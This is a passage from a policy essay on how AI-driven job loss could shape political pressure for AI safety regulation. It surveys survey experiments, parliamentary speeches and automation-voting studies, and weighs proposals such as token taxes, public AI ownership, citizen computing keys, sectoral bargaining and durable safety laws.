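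In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI would threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment but had no effect on their support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast clearly raised people's worry about losing their jobs, perhaps because they found it more believable.

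Seeing AI do their work may be more persuasive to workers. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos raised support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Using AI without that threat seems to have a different effect. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 British adults try generative AI. Those who tried it came to like it more and felt no greater risk to their jobs, yet became more supportive of progressive social policy.

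Losing a job to AI would presumably affect people more than watching a video does, though nobody can test that in an experiment. The small effects of forecasts therefore suggest that politicians can't create a backlash in advance by warning people, but they are only weak evidence that job losses wouldn't cause one. These experiments also measured support for protecting workers, redistributing income or regulating technology in general, so their results may not apply to rules against catastrophic AI.

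### Who gets the angry votes?

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied what politicians offer voters who worry about AI and work. They identified 5,317 speeches on the subject among more than 1.5 million given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to classify the speeches and checked its classifications against 728 human codings.

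Chueri and Törnberg distinguish between compensating people for losses after AI has changed their work and shaping the technology beforehand, by deciding how fast to adopt it and on what terms. AI safety regulation is a way of shaping the technology, since nobody could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Earlier research on automation assumed that politicians would argue mainly about compensation. Chueri and Törnberg expected politicians to focus more on the direction of the technology, and politicians hardly mentioned compensation.

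| Response to AI's effect on work | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling and investing in AI | Infrastructure, help for firms that adopt AI | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting AI | Safeguards, moratoriums, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, lessons in using AI | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours | 2.3% |

Politicians are therefore debating the direction of the technology, as a supporter of AI safety might hope, but most of them want to speed it up. The main exception is the radical left, which described AI as a threat to work in about nine in ten of its speeches that took a clear view. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80 to 86% of such speeches.

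The position of the radical right matters because it has gained votes from automation before. In a 2021 paper, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to automation from the occupations that person would probably have had before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. They didn't use current occupations because people who had lost their jobs to robots might already have moved to other work. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after adjusting for influences such as nativism and globalization.

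In 2018, Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found a similar pattern in the United States. Donald Trump did better in 2016 in areas where industry had adopted more robots. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if robot use had not grown in the years just before the election. All three states were so close that a small effect would have been enough. Their study compares areas rather than people, so it can't show that the workers whom robots replaced were the ones who switched to Trump.

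If AI has the same effect, people who lose their jobs to it may help elect politicians who want more AI. Earlier research cited by Battiston and colleagues found that promises to protect workers win less support when the threat is automation than when it is offshoring. This gives an advantage to parties that blame immigrants or foreign trade for lost jobs.

AI may turn out differently from robots. Most people know who makes ChatGPT but could not name a company that makes factory robots, and the heads of AI companies have publicly predicted the job losses. AI also threatens office workers, who are less likely than factory workers to vote for the radical right. And in the Navigator Research poll, 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, so a nationalist party that kept promoting AI could lose some of its own voters. Chueri and Törnberg think visible job losses might lead the radical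 right to change its position or revive the politics of compensation.

### When people would settle for something else

Compensation may become more popular once people need it. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which machines did almost all paid work. Most wanted the gains shared broadly and equally, according to Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. But people who want an equal share of AI's profits also want AI to be profitable. Politicians can also take credit for a payment more easily than for a safety rule, because voters see the money they receive but not the disaster a rule prevented.

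Displaced workers might also demand rules that have little to do with dangerous models. When politicians in the 33 parliaments did propose regulation in speeches about AI and work, 36.1% of it concerned copyright and the creative industries, and 27.2% concerned protecting people from losing their jobs. Chueri and Törnberg looked only at speeches connected with work, so they would have missed most debate about catastrophes, but their results show what politicians tend to propose when they are discussing jobs. Rules that protect jobs could still help safety indirectly, because AI companies would earn less if employers couldn't easily replace staff, and would have less to spend on training more powerful models.

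People could oppose safety rules if their income depended on AI companies. Mills Rodrigo argues that this dependence has already begun, because AI companies' rising valuations are holding up a stock market in which more working-class Americans than ever have money. Mass unemployability would make the dependence much stronger if governments paid people out of AI profits.

Suppose an unemployed woman receives $20,000 a year from a fund invested in AI companies, and a safety rule would cut that by $2,000. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that standard, the rule is worth it to her if it reduces her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than 1 in 6,500 a year. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1 in 100 a year, so the rule would only have to remove about 1.5% of that risk. She should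 support it if she believes anything close to his estimate. But she might well vote against it, because she has no wage to fall back on, the loss of $2,000 is certain, and she may doubt both the estimate and that the rule would work.

### Sudden or gradual job loss

Protest works best when many people are angry and most of them still have leverage. Suppose each worker who loses a job to AI makes four others afraid of losing theirs, and the leverage people get from working shrinks in proportion to the number displaced. Multiplying the share of workers who are angry or afraid by the share of leverage left gives a rough measure of pressure on the government.

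| Workers displaced | Angry or afraid | Leverage left | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 95% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 0.20 |

In this example, pressure peaks when AI has displaced a fifth of workers, while the workforce as a whole still has most of its leverage. If each displaced worker frightened only one other, the peak would be lower and would come when half of workers had been displaced. Real leverage would not fall so smoothly, since a few essential workers can keep a lot of it, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. But the example shows why fear among people who still have jobs matters so much. They can strike and pay taxes, and they are more likely to vote than people who have just lost their jobs.

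Gradual job loss would probably produce less fear. If AI displaced 2% of workers a year, mostly because firms hired fewer graduates, pressure would take ten years to peak in this model. In practice, it might never reach that peak, because people who lose their jobs when unemployment is low tend to blame themselves. If a fifth of workers lost their jobs within a year in a recession, it would be much harder to blame them for it.

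Sudden job loss would leave less time to act if it continued. If AI displaced another 10% of workers each year after that recession, pressure would stay at 0.5 or higher for three years, about as long as the 1970 workplace safety law took to pass. At 30% a year, it would stay there for only one year, less time than Congress needed to pass the 1966 car safety law. The best case for AI safety is therefore a sharp but limited shock followed by a pause. Even then, a government in a deep recession might be reluctant to restrict one of the few industries still growing.

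Anger over lost jobs could also come too late. In the earlier example of a dangerous system that appears in 2032, a law had to pass by 2030. If 2% of jobs were lost each year starting in 2028, pressure would peak in 2038. People would still have most of their leverage then, but the dangerous system would have existed for six years. Unless a severe shock comes before 2030, the demand for a timely law would have to come mostly from people who still have jobs.

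## What could replace the power that work gives people?

Even an angry jobless majority would need a way to pressure a government between elections. Premise 4 is that nothing else could exert pressure comparable to what people exert now through work, taxes and votes. Lawsuits and insurance can do so only for ordinary accidents. Most of the other candidates are institutions that don't exist yet, so there is little direct evidence about them.

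One way to judge a proposal is by whether it gives people something they can withhold, or only an income that others can withdraw. A nurse who rejects her hospital's terms can deprive it of her labor by stopping work. Someone who rejects the terms of a government payment can only turn it down, which saves the government money.

### Taxing AI use

AI companies often charge by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* for a tax on these sales. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe 10 cents on each dollar it billed. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so countries without AI companies could collect it too.

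Companies could evade the tax by reporting too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud provider that runs the model check the count from outside. If that failed, the provider would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's process for generating text. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods don't work yet, and that a company running an open model on its own machines could escape the tax.

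American politicians have proposed many taxes like this. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists token taxes alongside taxes on chips, data centers and robots, and argues that taxes can check companies' power as well as raise money. At first, a token tax would do little to check that power because it would apply only to final consumers. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay nothing extra.

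A tax on AI software might do even less later. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect AI software to become so abundant that most income goes to the owners of scarcer things, such as chips and robots. Revenue from the tax would then shrink as a share of the economy.

For AI safety, the more serious problem is that a token tax gives people nothing to withhold. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax soon because they fear that states that depend on AI revenue will lose their reason to care about citizens. But the tax is also AI revenue, so it would make a government more dependent on the industry. Irwin and colleagues also note that the United States and China could block such taxes elsewhere, as the United States tried to do when it threatened tariffs over European digital services taxes.

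How a government spends the money could matter more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. People in these jobs could withhold work that others need, such as child care. Workers would not have this leverage if the government instead created jobs that nobody would miss, or if robots could do the work.

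### Owning the companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in their own stock, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The stock would go into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. A first dividend of 5% would pay everyone in the country about $1,000, according to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026).

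Alaska shows how easily a government can cut this kind of income. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature had to approve the money each year. Voters then elected a governor who promised full payments, but the state has still mostly paid less than the old formula would give.

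Sanders's bill would pay a dividend, and it would also put the fund under an independent commission that could block company decisions that hurt the public. A determined commission might stop the release of an unsafe model without any new law. But the commission's members, not the public, would hold the veto, and a president friendly to the industry might try to appoint members who would never use it.

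Citizens could instead vote the shares themselves. They would first need shares with full voting rights, since founders often keep control through special stock. They would also have to use their votes. Individual American investors usually vote less than a third of their shares, while large institutions vote most of theirs. If citizens held half of an AI company and voted 30% of their shares, and the other owners voted 90%, citizens would cast only a quarter of the votes.

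Growiec and colleagues prefer broad ownership to taxes on AI software because it changes who owns the capital, not just who receives some of the income. They add that people must not be able to sell their holdings or accumulate more. Russia's experience in the early 1990s supports this restriction. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many poor people quickly sold theirs for cash, which helped a few investors take over much of Russian industry.

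Voting shares do pass the test, since owners can refuse to reelect directors. But citizens with a stake in AI profits might use their votes to oppose safety rules. The bill also needs support from legislators, and AI companies can lobby them or could threaten to move abroad.

Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Larsen and colleagues that is more compatible with safety. Countries would cap their total production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build within the cap, and share the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Lowering the cap would raise the price of each permit, so a stricter limit might not reduce the dividend. For example, a government would earn as much from selling 80 permits at 12.5 each as from selling 100 at 10. But people would still have nothing to withhold, and rival countries would have to agree on a cap.

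### A personal share of computing power

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes the closest substitute for the strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that a government that hands out wealth could later withhold it, so they suggest giving each person a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. A company would then have to rent computing power from people to run its models, and they could refuse.

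The proposal is only a few sentences long and doesn't say how big the shares should be. The earlier strike example gives a rough answer. Strikers who could hold out for 60 days had to stop more than a third of the firm's output. If output falls in proportion to computing power, people with keys who could hold out for 60 days would have to withhold more than a third of that power, and those who could hold out for only 30 days would have to withhold more than two thirds.

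| Computing power that needs a citizen's key | Citizens who must refuse, if they can last 60 days | Citizens who must refuse, if they can last 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | 44% | 89% |
| 50% | 67% | Not possible |
| 25% | Not possible | Not possible |

Thirty days may be more realistic, because people without wages might live on the rent from their shares. The real thresholds could also be higher, since a company that lost a third of its computing power would drop its least valuable work first and could rent more abroad.

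The law would have to make the keys cover a set percentage of all computing power, including new chips. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for leading AI models doubles every six months. If a country's stock of chips grew that fast, keys to half of today's chips would cover only an eighth of the total a year later.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a few organizations hold most of the capacity to train leading models, while public-interest users have orders of magnitude less. To create meaningful shares, a government would therefore have to take control of private computers rather than hand out its own, and the owners would fight that as hard as they would fight Sanders's bill.

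People would also need to organize. Each share would probably be a small fraction of one chip, so most people would lease theirs through a pool. The pool's managers might act like union leaders, or they might only seek the highest rent. Someone short of money might sign a ten-year lease for cash up front and have nothing left to withhold. A legal limit of three months per lease would prevent this, though companies would probably pay less for short leases.

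The biggest weakness is that the chips would sit in a company's data center, where the operator could tamper with the locks. The operator could also buy chips without locks. Once someone bypasses a lock, the chip works as well as before, whereas a government that orders a striking engineer back to work still needs her cooperation. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends tamper-evident cameras and location tracking to stop chip smuggling, and inspectors could use similar tools to catch cheating companies. But the inspectors would work for the government, which could override the locks itself by passing an emergency law or issuing itself a master key.

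Splitting the master key among courts, states and the chip's manufacturer would make an override harder. People could also keep their chips at home, but that would be expensive, and they would still depend on whoever made the models. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) makes this point about local computing in general. An override would at least be easy to notice, since it would take something from every citizen at once. That might make a government facing an election hesitate, but the keys would then depend on people's votes for protection, even though they were meant to make up for the weakness of those votes.

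Even a successful refusal might not stop a company from training a dangerous model. Training takes only part of a country's computing power, so the company could cut back its service to customers and keep training. Leases could restrict how the chips are used, but companies would have a reason to disguise their training runs.

### Bargaining for a whole industry

Other proposals try to strengthen workers while employers still need them. American unions mostly bargain with one employer at a time. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* defines sectoral bargaining as one or more unions negotiating with several employers over standards that then bind every workplace in an industry or region. Firms that automate recklessly could then no longer undercut firms that don't.

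Federal labor law overrides most state rules on private-sector bargaining. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November 2026, proposes that Congress make an exception for bargaining with multiple employers over AI. States could also create standards boards, public bodies that set minimum pay and oversee the use of technology across an industry, as PERI's *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards* proposes. These changes could help workers who aren't in unions, and Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* notes that the industries most exposed to AI are among the least unionized.

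The Economic Policy Institute also supports the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would legalize secondary boycotts and stop employers from permanently replacing strikers. The bill would make political strikes less risky, so it might increase workers' leverage over AI companies more than a standards board would.

All of this still depends on either the value of people's work or the goodwill of the government. The Nation's *How Workers Can Achieve Real Power* asks how sectoral bargaining would work under an anti-worker administration, and whether the minimum standards would become the maximum. The worry about an anti-worker administration is already realistic. In *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, Rhinehart (2026), a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, accuses President Trump of destroying the independence of the National Labor Relations Board by firing one of its members. In August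 2026 the Senate confirmed two nominees to the board, which was expected to reconsider union-friendly decisions, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*.

Workers could also sit on company boards. Roosevelt Forward's *To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power* (2025) describes a plan for federal charters that would require companies like Google and OpenAI to put workers on their boards and consider the effects of AI on society. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of most large companies, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. At an AI company, the workers on the board might own a lot of stock, as the OpenAI employees who defended Sam Altman did.

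*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes paying unions to run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would keep people connected to a union after they lose their jobs. Unions already manage unemployment insurance in Sweden, Denmark and Finland, where union membership is far higher than in the United States. Jobless people would still be unable to strike, but they would have an organization that could contact them before an election. A hostile government could cancel its contracts with unions, so they would also need other sources of money.

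### Keeping human work valuable

Drago and Laine would rather prevent people from becoming unnecessary, so they want developers to build technology that helps people stay economically relevant and makes it harder for a few organizations to monopolize AI. They compare this to ancient warfare, in which bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons. Iron later made it possible to arm whole armies, which spread power more widely.

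If this worked, people would keep the leverage they have now, and no government would need to create a substitute. For example, a nurse with a tool that made her better at diagnosis would still have something the hospital needed. But the hospital will keep her only while she adds more than she costs. Once AI works better alone, competition pushes hospitals to drop her, and Drago and Laine themselves expect such incentives to shape societies in the long run. Better tools might delay the loss of most people's leverage, but nobody can be confident that they would prevent it permanently.

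A law can also make people necessary by requiring, say, a licensed engineer's approval before a power company lets AI control its equipment. The engineers could then refuse, however capable the AI was. But they would be a small group, and legislators could remove the requirement.

### Passing a law that lasts

The public could also use its remaining leverage to pass a safety law that would survive after that leverage is gone. The American system would help protect such a law, because repeal usually takes both houses of Congress and the president. But Congress could weaken the law much more easily by giving the regulator too little money.

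It is harder to weaken a law by underfunding its regulator if companies need the regulator to act. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a new drug if the government didn't object within a set period, usually 60 days. Since 1962, it has had to wait for approval. A shortage of reviewers therefore hurts drug companies, and in 1992 they accepted fees to pay for more reviewers. Employers have no such reason to want more OSHA inspectors. The MONITOR Act's approval rule for advanced AI models resembles the later drug law in this respect. But a regulator that depends on industry fees may approve products too readily, and companies may attack the approval requirement itself.

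Guaranteed funding offers limited protection, because later officials can decline it or cut it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and funded it through the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget. In 2025 the bureau's acting head declined to request the next installment, and Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

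A law can also let people outside the federal government enforce it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 allows private citizens to sue polluters. States can act as a backup, but federal agencies may resist. California passed a law letting the state labor board step in when the national board cannot do its job. Law360's *NLRB Seeks To Permanently Block Calif. Fill-In Law* reports that the national board asked a court to strike the law down.

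There are good reasons not to fix rules too soon. In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology: when change is easy, nobody knows what harm to expect, and by the time the harm is clear, change has become difficult and expensive. An early AI law could also measure the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training as a sign of a model's risk. But Irwin and colleagues point out that developers can make a model do the same work with half the computation, so a dangerous model could fall below a fixed threshold. A weak early law might also satisfy voters and reduce the pressure for a better one.

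A sensible compromise is to make the basic duties permanent and let the regulator change the technical measures. The law could require developers to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, while officials update the tests. It could also require a review after a few years but stay in force unless Congress votes to change it. That would be safer than making the law expire unless renewed, which lawmakers often do when they are uncertain, but which would be a mistake here if people had less leverage by the time of the renewal vote.

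Each of these proposals needs the consent of people whose power it would limit. Politicians sometimes accept such limits when they expect to lose an election, because the same limits will bind their opponents. Neither American party can be sure of controlling the government when the most dangerous AI systems arrive, so both have some reason to want a regulator that the other could not easily capture. That reason would disappear if one party came to expect AI to keep it in power.
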